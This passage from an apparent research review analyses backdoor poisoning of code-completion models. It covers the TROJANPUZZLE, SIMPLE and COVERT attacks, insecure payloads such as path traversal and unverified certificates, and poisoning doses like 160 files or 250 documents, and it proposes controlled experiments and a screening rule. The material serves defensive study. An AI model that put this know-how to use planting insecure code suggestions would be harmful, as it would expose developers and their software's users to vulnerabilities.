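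The reported TROJANPUZZLE success rates do not rise with the payloads' counts, because the server address had the lowest rate, at 1.9%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to missing quotation marks. The model often produced the right address without them, which they did not count because it is a syntax error. If those outputs were counted, the rates would rise with the payloads' counts, at 8.0%, 21.3% for the server address, and 39.6%. With only three payloads, that order could easily be chance. The attack also withheld something different in each case: `render` for Flask, the address for the server, and `False` for the certificate check. Since `False` is one of the most common words in Python, how easily the model can supply the missing piece may matter more than how rare the whole payload is.

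### Six payloads and three sizes of model

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) tested a wider range of payloads with indirect poisoning. The poisoned files contained the payload as code with one token changed, and the model had to derive the correct token from the trigger in the prompt. In one version, it could copy the token from the trigger, as in TROJANPUZZLE. In a harder version, the trigger contained a different token, and the model had to learn how that token related to the correct one.

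They fine-tuned CodeGen models of three sizes for one epoch at a poisoning rate of 2%, ten times the rate in Aghakhani and colleagues' study. For the harder version, the table gives the share of suggestions that contained the payload when the prompt included the trigger. The counts come from Aghakhani and colleagues and cover the three payloads used in both studies.

| Payload | Earlier count | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
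|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, CWE-22 | 504 | 64% | 77% | 73% |
| ECB encryption, CWE-327 | none | 57% | 69% | 13% |
| YAML loading, CWE-502 | 87 | 41% | 14% | 12% |
| Unverified certificates, CWE-295 | none | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Flask, CWE-79 | 7 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Low iteration count, CWE-916 | none | 1% | 1% | 0% |

For the three shared payloads, success rises with the earlier counts at every model size. This is the closest independent match to the claim about rarity, and it is clearer than the 2023 experiment, in which the YAML payload did as well as path traversal. The result comes from a different research group, using different code and a different attack. But it adds no new payloads, so whatever else makes the Flask payload difficult could have produced the same order again. The three model sizes are not independent tests either, because they belong to one family and share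 payloads.

Rubel and colleagues also attribute some of their weak results to rarity, writing that the Flask and certificate payloads suffer because they are "rare code for common programming tasks". They give no occurrence counts for any payload to support this, only the percentage of files that contain each trigger. Their explanation also combines two causes, the rarity of the payload and the abundance of its context. Yan and colleagues' figure of 471 files can't be used as the missing count for the certificate payload, because they counted a different call, even though both payloads have the same CWE number.

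The order of the other payloads changes with model size. ECB is far ahead of the certificate payload in the two smaller models but behind it in the largest. Even without the trigger, the largest model suggested ECB 12% of the time and the certificate payload 11% of the time, and the trigger added one percentage point for ECB and eleven for the certificate payload. A payload's frequency in public code is the same for every model size, so it cannot by itself explain why ECB went from one of the easiest payloads to implant to one of the hardest. The researchers designed the harder version using the smallest model's internal representation of tokens, which may have made the attack less suitable for the two larger models.

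The attack method can matter a great deal for a single payload. In the smallest model, the low iteration count appeared in only 1% of suggestions in the harder version but 68% in the copying version, at the same poisoning rate. The payload was equally rare in both tests, although the triggers also differed. Rubel and colleagues attribute the harder version's failure to how it had to represent a number, which is unrelated to how often programmers choose low iteration counts.

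The copying version also allows a check on the base rate, because the researchers fine-tuned the smallest model on clean files for comparison.

| Payload | Clean fine-tuning | 0.2% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, CWE-22 | 3% | 13% | 64% | 66% |
| Low iteration count, CWE-916 | 0% | 32% | 65% | 68% |
| SQL injection, CWE-89 | 3% | 11% | 7% | 6% |

The low iteration count was the easiest payload to implant at the lowest poisoning rate, even though the clean model never suggested it. Path traversal and SQL injection both started at 3%. Path traversal caught up once there was more poison, but SQL injection never became common. The starting rates in the first column therefore did not determine the rates after poisoning. The exact probability behind the low iteration count's 0% is unknown, but it is very unlikely to exceed 3%. This payload also had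 an advantage in the test, because its prompts ended inside the function call and the model only had to supply the arguments, while for the other two it had to write the whole line.

Rubel and colleagues tested a model's ability to copy a token separately from its tendency to produce a particular payload. They changed the trigger so that the token to be copied was arbitrary, and checked whether the model put it in the right place. With the path traversal attack, models of all three sizes did this about equally well. Yet the 2-billion-parameter model produced the real payload, `send_file`, in only 37% of suggestions, compared with 66% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger one. It had learned the copying rule but tended not to apply it when the result was `send_file`. This resistance to a specific payload occurred with the most common of the three payloads that Aghakhani and colleagues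 counted.

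## Telling payload rarity apart from context frequency and the number of poisoned files

These experiments vary in more than the payload's rarity. The trigger context can be common or rare in the clean training files, the attacker can plant more or fewer poisoned files, and the trigger can be an ordinary word or a strange one. If one of these changes along with the payload's rarity, readers cannot tell from the success rates alone which change made the difference.

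### Clean examples of the trigger context

To find files to poison, Aghakhani and colleagues searched the first 40% of their collection, about 246,000 files, for the secure alternatives. They found 1,345 files that call `render_template`, 862 that call `yaml.safe_load` and 88 that call `send_from_directory`. The clean fine-tuning files came from another part of the same collection, so they should contain these calls about as often. The rate for `render_template` was one file in 183, so about 437 of the 79,840 clean files would contain this secure Flask call, compared with 160 poisoned files.

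| Payload | Occurrence count | Context files found | Expected clean context files in the fine-tuning set | Poisoned files per clean context file | Poisoned share of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask, CWE-79 | 7 | 1,345 | 437 | 0.37 | 27% |
| YAML, CWE-502 | 87 | 862 | 280 | 0.57 | 36% |
| SQL injection, CWE-89 | not given | 249 | 81 | 2.0 | 66% |
| Path traversal, CWE-22 | 504 | 88 | 29 | 5.6 | 85% |

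The last column is q in the two-option calculation, the value that the payload's probability approaches during training. Among the three payloads with known counts, the shares and the counts follow the same order, from Flask (lowest) to path traversal (highest). The rarer payloads therefore also had more competition from clean files. Payload rarity and context frequency predict the same ranking, so the study's success rates cannot separate their effects.

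The two versions of the study give some reason to prefer context frequency over payload rarity as the explanation. The 2023 attacks used a trigger that the clean files presumably lacked, so a model that had learned to recognise the trigger would have seen few clean examples of the secure alternative alongside it. With SIMPLE, the Flask payload caught up with the others after two epochs. The 2024 attacks had no separate trigger, so every clean Flask file competed with the poisoned ones, and SIMPLE had difficulty with the Flask payload too, although the payload's occurrence count was still 7. However, the 2024 attacks also used fewer original files, which could have contributed. Competition also cannot easily explain why COVERT almost always failed on Flask in 2023, when the trigger should have reduced competition.

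The attacks worked best on path traversal and YAML, which is another problem for the context explanation. The SQL payload had far fewer clean context files than the YAML payload, about 81, so it should have been easier to implant. The comparison is imperfect because the 249 SQL files include every query with a parameter, whether or not it was secure. The SQL payload is also harder to write, since the model has to compose a query that suits the program and put quotation marks in the right places. Even with these caveats, context frequency alone does not correctly rank all four payloads by how easy they were to implant.

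In one case from the rerun by Yan and colleagues, the two explanations lead to different predictions. The certificate payload was about twenty times as common as the server-address payload, but its context was also ten times as common. By the same estimate as before, a set of 80,000 files would contain about 760 clean examples of the certificate context and 75 of the server context. In prompts without the trigger, the certificate payload appeared far less often than the server address, as context frequency would predict and payload rarity would not. With the trigger present, SIMPLE implanted both about equally well. This would be expected if clean examples restrain a payload mainly when no trigger distinguishes poisoned prompts from clean ones.

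Another result from the same study weakens that account. Yan and colleagues also used a Flask import, rather than a comment, as the trigger for the direct Jinja call. Ordinary Flask programs contain such imports, so clean examples should again have competed with the poisoned ones. SIMPLE still produced the payload in 174, 172 and 170 of 400 suggestions after one, two and three epochs, or 43% overall, slightly more than the 39% with a comment as the trigger. Clean Flask code did not prevent the attack, although its effect may depend on how many clean files contained the same import.

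Context frequency also affects how rare a payload is relative to its secure alternative before fine-tuning. Scaling the context counts up to the whole collection of Aghakhani and colleagues gives about 3,400 files with the secure Flask call and 2,200 with the secure YAML call. That is one Flask payload for every 480 files with its secure alternative, and one YAML payload for every 25. These ratios differ by a factor of 19, which is a factor of about 12 from the payloads' own counts multiplied by 1.6 from their contexts. Payload rarity therefore probably accounted for most of the Flask payload's disadvantage relative to YAML before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the 160 poisoned files made the two payloads almost equally common, and the remaining difference was in the number of clean examples.

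### Larger fine-tuning sets

If clean examples make a payload harder to poison into a model, adding more of them should weaken the attack. Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files but kept the same 160 poisoned files, which halved the poisoning rate and doubled the expected number of clean context files.

| Average attack@10 over three epochs | 80,000 files | 160,000 files |
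|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 36.25% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 34.79% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 20.42% | 20.0% |

SIMPLE had 27 fewer successes in 480 tests, a difference that could be due to chance. The obvious objection to the context explanation is that doubling the competition had little effect.

But attack@10 is a poor measure of dilution. In the doubled set, the poisoned share of the context would fall from 27% to 15% for Flask, from 36% to 22% for YAML, from 66% to 50% for SQL injection and from 85% to 74% for path traversal. If the payloads' probabilities matched these shares on every prompt, their average share of suggestions would fall from 54% to 40%, but average attack@10 would fall only from 99% to 93%. The observed drops in attack@10 for SIMPLE and COVERT are about that size. The calculation does not describe these models well, because their real success rates were far below 99%, but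 it shows that substantial dilution can leave attack@10 almost unchanged.

The researchers also tripled the fine-tuning set to 240,000 files, but only for path traversal. The highest attack@10 was 77.5% for SIMPLE, 80% for COVERT and 55% for TROJANPUZZLE, almost the same as with the original set. Path traversal was the context least likely to show dilution, because the tripled set would contain only about 86 clean examples alongside 160 poisoned files. A tripled set for the Flask payload would contain about 1,300 clean examples alongside 160 poisoned files.

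### Why rare contexts may be easier to poison

In theory, the amount of poison needed may depend on how common the context is. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) consider classification, in which a model chooses one label for each input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learning method can usually predict the right label for a particular input. They conjecture that an attacker can reduce any method to guessing on that input by changing about N/n of the N training examples, up to a constant factor. If the best method needs 100 clean examples, poisoning about 1% of the training set would be enough, and if it needs 10,000, about 0.01%.

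Intuitively, a learner needs n examples to learn the task. If an attacker has poisoned one in every n examples, a random sample of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average, so the sample is no longer reliable.

Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for several simple problems. The one closest to a specific code context has m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. Each input appears about N/m times in a training set of N examples. The learner needs a number of examples proportional to m before it is likely to have seen a particular input, and the attacker needs to change a number of examples proportional to N/m to overcome those of that input.

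A related theorem in the same paper applies more directly to code. Suppose two collections of code are identical except that one always follows the trigger context with the secure alternative and the other with the payload. If the context appears in a fraction f of files, a learner needs a number of files at least proportional to 1/f to tell the collections apart. An attacker can make the first collection look like the second by changing about a fraction f of its files. In a set of 80,000 files, the attacker would have to change about 437 for the Flask context, where 1/f is about 183, but only about 29 for path traversal.

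These numbers are the counts of clean context files from the first table, so the conjecture is a more formal version of the argument about competition. It does not predict the exact dose for a code model, because a code model also learns about a context from similar code elsewhere. The conjecture also concerns the best possible learner, and a real one may fail with much less poison. Finally, the theoretical attacker can remove clean examples, which somebody publishing files on GitHub cannot do.

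The conjecture also leaves out payload rarity. For the two problems that require a learner to match labels to inputs from scratch, the proofs consider only methods that treat all labels alike, so that swapping two labels in the relevant training examples also swaps their predicted probabilities. A pre-trained code model does not treat labels alike, because it starts with a strong preference for `render_template` over the direct Jinja call. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect context frequency to matter, but no reason to doubt that payload rarity matters.

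*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates attacks meant to damage a model's predictions in general, since the same poisoned examples may not be able to affect many different inputs at once. An attack on a code model has a narrower target, but it still has to work in many programs the attacker has never seen. The number of poisoned files that changes the suggestion for one prompt may not be enough to change it across a whole context.

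The best experimental evidence that context frequency has an effect comes from models that turn written descriptions into pictures. In the simplest poisoning attack in *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) paired descriptions of one thing, such as a dog, with pictures of another, such as a cat. The described concept corresponds to the trigger context in code, and the substituted picture to the payload. These models train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but few of the pictures show any one concept. In one popular collection of 600 million, more than 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the descriptions.

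They attacked 15 objects that differed in how often they occurred in the training data, and succeeded more often with the rarer ones. Success depended only weakly on how often an object's name appeared, but strongly on its semantic frequency, which also counts descriptions of related things, such as puppies and wolves for dogs. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, the word "neon" appeared in 0.024% of descriptions, but 0.93% were about neon or something related to it.

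Shan and colleagues also added clean pictures of the target concept and related concepts to the training set of a model trained from scratch. They used a stronger attack, in which the poisoned pictures were optimised to have more influence on training. The number of poisoned pictures needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the number of clean ones, and averaged about 2% of it. The 2% figure doesn't apply to code, because the pictures were optimised, but the proportional increase is what we'd expect from the argument about competition.

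The same study suggests that examples seen before fine-tuning matter much less. With the simple attack, a model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean examples related to each concept. Adding 500 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 77%, and 1,000 gave 92%, as judged by an image classifier. Models that were already trained had seen an average of 986,000 clean examples per concept. When the researchers updated them with 100,000 new ones, 750 poisoned examples still gave a success rate of 85%. These models had seen more than 400 times as many clean examples before the attack, but about as many poisoned examples were needed. If code models behave similarly, what a model learned before fine-tuning may protect it less than the rarity explanation requires.

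Shan and colleagues did not test whether rare substitutes were harder to implant. They chose the substitute at random and counted an attack as successful whenever the classifier labeled the picture as anything other than the requested concept. Their study is therefore evidence that context frequency affects poisoning, but it doesn't show whether payload rarity does.

Their results suggest that, for code, searching for one secure call may undercount the clean examples that compete with the poisoned ones. A model might also learn how to fill a template safely from Django programs, and how to send a file safely from programs that use neither Flask nor `send_from_directory`. The estimates of 437 and 29 clean files omit such examples.

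### The number of poisoned files

An attacker can choose how many poisoned files to publish but not how much other code the model's makers collect, so it matters whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned files or on the poisoning rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At the standard setting, the smallest trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

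The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of poisoned documents predicted success much better than their share of the training tokens did. In separate experiments, the researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

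This is compatible with *Nightshade*, in which more clean data required more poison, because the two studies added different kinds of clean data. Shan and colleagues added clean examples of the concept they were attacking, while Souly and colleagues added ordinary text. That text would rarely if ever contain the trigger phrase, so the model would not learn a different response to the phrase from it.

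The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues also increased the total amount of clean data while keeping the clean examples that competed most directly with the poisoned ones in proportion to them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack, but the added examples were harmless requests. The number of clean harmful requests, which taught the model to refuse, always matched the number of poisoned ones.

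A code attack without a separate trigger relies on a common context, such as Flask files. If the model's makers collect twice as many files, the same 160 poisoned files will compete with roughly twice as many clean Flask files, even if the rest of the new code has no effect. A near-constant number of poisoned files should be enough when the attacker has a distinctive trigger, but perhaps not when the attack relies on a common context.

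The near-constant number also helps explain why doubling the fine-tuning set had little effect on the attacks of Aghakhani and colleagues. Their models updated their parameters once per batch of 96 files. About 146 batches in each epoch would contain at least one poisoned file with the original set, and about 153 with the doubled set, so the model had nearly the same number of opportunities to learn the payload. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of batches containing poisoned examples matters, because packing many poisoned examples into each batch made the examples less effective.

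In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) poisoned code models that summarize Java functions. The trigger was a line of code that does nothing, and the payload was a sentence falsely describing the function as loading training data safely. They kept the number of poisoned functions at 20 and increased the size of the training set. For two of their three models, the table shows the share of triggered functions for which the model wrote the payload when the trigger was identical each time.

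| Training set | CodeT5 | CodeT5+ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 300,000 functions | over 70% | over 60% |
| 454,451 functions | 2.16% | 2.94% |

With a trigger whose details varied, CodeT5 reached 14.1% in the largest set. The third model, PLBART, never wrote the payload with 20 poisoned functions among 100,000 or more. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that 20 poisoned functions among 454,451 can implant the behaviour, and it did sometimes appear, but the attack had become much weaker. The number of poisoned examples is therefore not the only thing that matters, even with a distinctive trigger.

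The poisoning rate alone also doesn't predict whether an attack will work. At a rate of 0.01%, no attack worked in a set of 10,000 functions, one of them poisoned. Every type of trigger worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ at the same rate in a set of 200,000, where 20 were poisoned. Studies that report only a rate leave out information needed to compare their results.

In most of the runs with 10,000 functions, success rose from zero to more than 80% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 3 to 9. This steep rise makes it hard to compare payloads by testing only one number of poisoned examples. If one payload needs 5 poisoned examples and another needs 8, an experiment with 6 would make the second look almost impossible to implant, while an experiment with 20 would show no difference. A modest effect of payload rarity could therefore look very large or disappear, depending on how many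 poisoned files the researchers chose.

Training settings can change this threshold. In the same study, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, average success fell from over 80% when the model updated after every function to under 5% when it updated after every 32. A poisoning rate that works in one study may therefore fail in another, even if the payloads are equally rare.

Neither study varied the payload's rarity. Wang, Yang and colleagues used the same false sentence throughout their main comparisons. Souly and colleagues tested several behaviours, but not as a series from common to rare, and they leave to future work whether more complex behaviours need more data. Their gibberish experiment shows that a model can learn very improbable output from 250 documents. But any gibberish counted as a success, whereas a code model has to produce one particular call. Each document also contained between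 400 and 900 random tokens, which gave the model many chances to learn.

### Rare triggers

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested whether rare words make better triggers. They inserted 96 six-letter words, each found in 0.1% to 1% of the training functions, into the same line of inactive code. They trained separate models with each word and compared the word's frequency with the attack's success. The correlations were −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART, so rarer words worked somewhat better. The CodeT5+ result could easily be due to chance, since almost all attacks on it succeeded. Even for PLBART, word frequency accounted for only about 16% of the variation in attack success.

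They then tried six symbols that never appeared in the training data, such as Greek letters and emojis. In 17 of 18 tests, the symbols succeeded more often than the ordinary words did on average. They also almost never caused the payload to appear when the trigger was absent.

According to the researchers, a rare word has few other associations in the clean data, so the model can connect it with the payload more easily. A rare context should help an attacker for the same reason. A trigger marks out a small part of the context, and if the trigger is rare, that part has few clean examples.

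The explanation does not apply to rare payloads. In the two-option calculation, a rare trigger helps the attacker by raising q, because a larger share of the examples containing it are poisoned. A rare payload leaves q unchanged but lowers the starting probability, which slows the attack.

A distinctive trigger should help most when the context is common. Aghakhani and colleagues added a unique line naming an author to the prompts and poisoned files for path traversal. After one epoch, the three attacks had an average attack@50 of 81%, about the same as the 80%, 80% and 77.5% without the line. The fine-tuning set probably contained only about 29 clean examples of that context, so the trigger had little competition to remove. Testing such a line in the Flask attack would have been more informative, because about 437 clean examples competed with that payload.

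### The direction of each effect

| Quantity | Effect on attack success as it increases | Likely reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload rarity | Lower, especially early in training or with indirect poisoning | The payload starts at a lower probability | The Flask payload is often hard to implant, but its context is also common |
| Context frequency | Lower | More clean examples teach the secure alternative | Clear for image generators; mixed for code models |
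| Number of poisoned files | Higher, sometimes abruptly | The model trains on the payload more often | Strong for distinctive triggers; a larger clean set can still weaken the attack |
| Trigger rarity | Slightly higher | Fewer clean examples contain the trigger | Weak correlations in two of three code summarisers; stronger results for unseen symbols |

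## How to test the effect of rarity under control

None of these studies changed a payload's rarity before fine-tuning while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this by replacing the payload with a call to an invented library, which has no effect on security. Training lowers the loss on such a call in the same way as on an insecure one, so rarity should affect both alike, at least in models that nobody has trained to avoid insecure code. Demonstration files would replace the poisoned files, using the invented call where programmers would normally use another. Small models are enough, and the researchers should not release them, because a model could recommend the invented library and someone could publish malicious code under its name.

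### Planting an invented call at known counts

In the simplest version, researchers train four small models from scratch on the same code, except that the invented call appears 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. They then fine-tune all four on the same demonstration files and compare how often each model suggests the call in new programs. Because the researchers choose the counts, they can make a call rare without also making it obscure or awkward, as a rare call in public code might be.

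A single invented call might have a name that is unusually easy or hard to learn. In *Hubble*, a study of how models memorise text, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by randomly assigning book passages, biographies and test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also deleted 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the counts were accurate. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set. Similarly, one model's training data could contain 80 invented calls, with 20 randomly assigned to each of four counts. Each call would have its own trigger context, such as reading a settings file or formatting a date.

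With four such models, the researchers can rotate the counts. A call with 0 occurrences in one model would have 10 in the next, 100 in the third and 1,000 in the fourth. The researchers can then compare each call with itself across the four counts, and an awkward name lowers its success at every count.

Each planted call should replace the usual call in a different program. Repeating one program would mainly teach the model that program, and adding new programs would make the trigger context more common along with the payload. If the context occurs 10,000 times, the four counts of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 planted calls put the payload in 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of those occurrences.

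A study should also spread the planted calls throughout training, because Wei and colleagues found that models can forget inserted text that stops appearing. Their models also memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in 500 billion tokens of training data instead of 100 billion. The same number of occurrences may therefore teach a model less in a larger corpus, so researchers should report the corpus size with the counts.

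Fine-tuning a separate copy of each model for each call would take 320 short runs. This is practical, since Sun and colleagues trained on each of their 1,320 texts separately. Teaching all 80 calls in one run would take less compute, but learning one call might affect another. *Train Once, Answer All* tested for such effects by briefly training a model on data from one experiment at a time and checking whether the outcomes of the others changed. Its ten experiments did not affect each other, but training on the answers to an easy set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points. Invented calls may be similar enough to interfere in the same way.

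### Comparing natural calls

A companion study should use real calls. It needs an open model with searchable training data. It also needs at least 20 harmless calls that appear in that data between a few times and many thousands of times. Each call needs a more common alternative that does the same job. In Python, for example, `statistics.fmean` and `statistics.mean` both compute an average. For each pair, the researchers would count how often the rarer call appears in the training data and then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model to prefer that call.

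This study checks whether an effect found with planted calls is large enough to notice among real ones. It cannot establish cause by itself, because programmers may avoid a call for a reason that also makes it hard to learn, such as complicated arguments.

The counts must cover every stage of training before the fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose second training stage used 100 billion tokens, including 10 billion tokens of source code. The developers prepared this code for fill-in-the-middle training, which moves part of a file to the end so that the model learns to fill gaps. An exact search would miss a call that this rearrangement had split.

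### What to hold fixed or record

| Item | Invented calls | Natural calls |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration files | Use the same programs at every count | Use the same number for each call, with programs of similar length |
| Clean context files | Use the same fine-tuning set at every count | Select files so that each context is equally common, or record the number |
| Payload length in tokens | Invent names of equal length | Record the length and where the call first differs from its alternative |
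| Base rate | Measure before fine-tuning, from token probabilities | The same |
| Sampling temperature | Fix at 1, without a top-p limit | The same |
| Random seeds | Repeat with several, using the same ones at every count | The same |

Aghakhani and colleagues reported the best result from three temperatures, and fixing the temperature in advance avoids this selection. Random seeds set the order of the training files and the sampling of suggestions, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much results vary by chance.

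Names of equal length can still differ in how easy they are to learn. *Train Once, Answer All* found that strings of rare tokens were easier to memorise than strings of random tokens. An invented call could therefore be easy to learn because its name contains a rare token, however rarely the call itself appears. The names at each count should contain a similar mix of common and rare tokens.

Because planting more copies is meant to raise the base rate, researchers can balance the groups by how probable each item was before planting. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) did this for passages from books. It measured the perplexity of each passage with a model trained only on web pages, then formed 12 groups of 2,810 passages with similar perplexities. The passages appeared between 1 and 128 times in training, depending on the group. For invented calls, the model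 trained on zero copies of a call provides the same baseline.

### Outcome measures and the regression

The study needs at least two outcome measures. The first is the change in the payload's log-odds from before to after fine-tuning, averaged over the test prompts. The second is success over base rate, which is the share of suggestions that contain the payload after fine-tuning minus the share before.

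These measures can give opposite results. In the two-option calculation, the first 62 poisoned examples raised the rarer payload's log-odds more than the common one's, but raised its probability much less. A researcher who reported only the change in log-odds could conclude that rarity helps an attacker.

A regression can then estimate the effect of the count while allowing for the other differences:

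ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + b · log₁₀(count + 1) + c · length + d · log₁₀(context files) + e · z₀ + payload effect + run effect.

Here, s is the probability that a suggestion contains the payload after fine-tuning, and z₀ is the payload's log-odds before fine-tuning. The coefficient b is the increase in the log-odds of success for roughly every tenfold increase in the count. Adding 1 to the count keeps the logarithm defined at zero and spaces the four planted counts almost evenly, at 0, 1.04, 2.00 and 3.00. The payload effect allows each call to be easier or harder to poison than its measurements predict, and the run effect allows for similar differences between training runs.

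Researchers should run the regression both with and without z₀. Without z₀, b measures the whole effect of the count, while adding z₀ limits b to the effect that remains after accounting for the starting probability. If b is clearly positive without z₀ and close to zero with it, the results support the explanation that rarity works by lowering the starting probability. A researcher who ran only the regression with z₀ could wrongly conclude that the count has no effect.

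The slope b also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. If starting probabilities rose in proportion to the counts, the two-option calculation would give a b of about 1.9 after 62 demonstrations, 0.7 after 158 and 0.4 after 240. Researchers should measure success at several points during fine-tuning. This would suggest that rarity only delays learning if b shrinks towards zero, or that it also limits how likely the payload can become if b stays constant.

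### How many prompts and how many payloads

Suppose one payload succeeds on 60% of prompts and another on 80%. The number of prompts needed for each is

n = (1.96 · √(2 · 0.7 · 0.3) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.2))² / 0.2² ≈ 81.1,

or 82 when rounded up. The 0.7 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it is real. With the 40 prompts that Aghakhani and colleagues used for each weakness, the power would be only about 50%.

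But 82 prompts per payload would show only that these two payloads differ. Payloads of equal rarity also vary, so showing that rare payloads differ from common ones requires several of each. Suppose the true success rates of payloads with the same count have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is plausible because the six payloads in the harder attack by Rubel and colleagues had a standard deviation of 28 points on the smallest model, although rarity may account for part of that. The following table shows what is needed to detect a difference between average success rates of 60% and 80%, again with 80% power.

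| Prompts per payload | Payloads per group | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 220 |
| 40 | 18 | 720 |
| 400 | 16 | 6,400 |

Using 400 prompts per payload instead of 40 reduces the number of payloads needed by only two, and even with unlimited prompts, 16 would still be needed. The 20 invented calls at each count would be enough with 40 prompts each. Rotating the counts makes the comparison even more sensitive, because it removes differences between calls that stay constant across counts.

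A study of natural calls needs at least 20 of them. With 20, it has 80% power only if the correlation between success and the logarithm of the count is about 0.59 or more, meaning that rarity explains at least a third of the variation in success. Detecting a correlation of 0.4, the strongest that Wang, Yang and colleagues found for the frequency of trigger words, would take about 47 calls.

### How the study could go wrong

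| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The invented call was already familiar | A model with no planted copies suggests it before fine-tuning |
| Planting did not make the call more familiar | The starting log-odds are no higher at 1,000 copies than at 0 |
| There were too few or too many demonstrations | Success is near 0% or 100% at every count, although the log-odds differ |
| The model memorised the demonstration files | It suggests the call in those files but not in new programs |
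| Learning one call affected another | Fine-tuning on a call alone gives a different result |
| One unusual payload produced the slope | Leaving that payload out changes b substantially |
| Chance differences between runs hid the effect | Results vary as much between seeds as between counts |

If planting leaves the starting log-odds unchanged, the experiment has not varied the model's familiarity with the payload. Finding no difference in how easily the model is poisoned would then not be evidence that familiarity doesn't matter.

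*FictionalQA* (2025), a set of invented documents for studying memorisation, shows one way to check that material is unfamiliar to a model. Models reproduced almost none of the documents before training on them, and afterwards still reproduced almost none of those held out of training.

### Open models and the closest existing studies

Training models from scratch for this purpose is now practical. *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 published them with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training). Pre-training the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, so four models of that size would take about four days. However, that day of training covers hundreds of billions of tokens, so 10 planted calls might have little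 effect. The models also use mostly recurrent layers, unlike CodeGen, so a result might need checking on a standard transformer.

Simpler text allows an even smaller experiment. *LECAT* (2026) trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on simple stories, adding material about two invented categories at every hundredth sample. But a study of code would need a model that can write working programs.

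Researchers can also start from a checkpoint and plant the calls during further training. *Train Once, Answer All* provides software for this that works with OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues took three checkpoints from different points in one pre-training run and trained each on ten batches of poisoned data. The attack worked equally well on all three, so the amount of clean text a model had already trained on made no visible difference. But they did not vary how often that text contained the payload.

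Olmo 3 is one candidate for studying natural calls. Another is the set of six K2 Horizon models from the research institute IFM, which come with intermediate checkpoints (Reuters, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). Even with access to the files, researchers may have to build a search index before they can count quickly.

Existing studies have done parts of this experiment. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) used 500 passages at each of several repetition counts, from 1 to 128, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. It measured how well the models recalled the passages, not how easily later training could change their output. Sun and colleagues related starting probability to how far new text spreads, and Wang, Yang and colleagues varied the rarity of triggers, but neither study varied how often a payload had occurred.

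Researchers could run a pilot study without any new pre-training by using the models from Wei and colleagues. They could fine-tune these models on the inserted biographies and compare how quickly the models learn those that appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They could measure each biography's baseline probability with matching models trained without the insertions. The pilot would test whether earlier occurrences of a text speed up later learning when the number of occurrences is random, but it could not settle the question for code because the biographies are English text.

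## What payload rarity means for screening training code

Rarity may slow poisoning down, and it makes a payload easier to find in the training data, because a call that programmers hardly ever write becomes conspicuous when an attacker adds 160 copies of it. A common payload gives the defender neither advantage. Counting how often a payload appears therefore works well only for rare payloads, and it fails even for those if the poisoned files do not contain the complete payload.

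### How far 160 poisoned files raise a count

If the payloads that Aghakhani and colleagues counted were spread evenly across their collection, a clean set of 80,000 files would contain about 1 Flask payload, 11 YAML payloads and 66 path traversal payloads. Adding 160 poisoned files with one payload each would multiply the Flask count by about 180, the YAML count by 15 and the path traversal count by 3.4.

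Collections of code also differ for innocent reasons. If a new set came from projects that used each call twice as often, it would contain one extra Flask payload and 66 extra path traversal payloads. A defender who found 66 extra path traversal payloads could not tell from the count whether the projects were different or an attacker had planted 66 files. Finding 66 extra Flask payloads would be much harder to explain innocently.

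### A screening rule

To turn this into a rule, a defender needs a list of security-relevant calls and a trusted reference corpus, such as a collection that predates the suspected poisoning. The expected count of each call is

count in the reference corpus × files in the new set ÷ files in the reference corpus.

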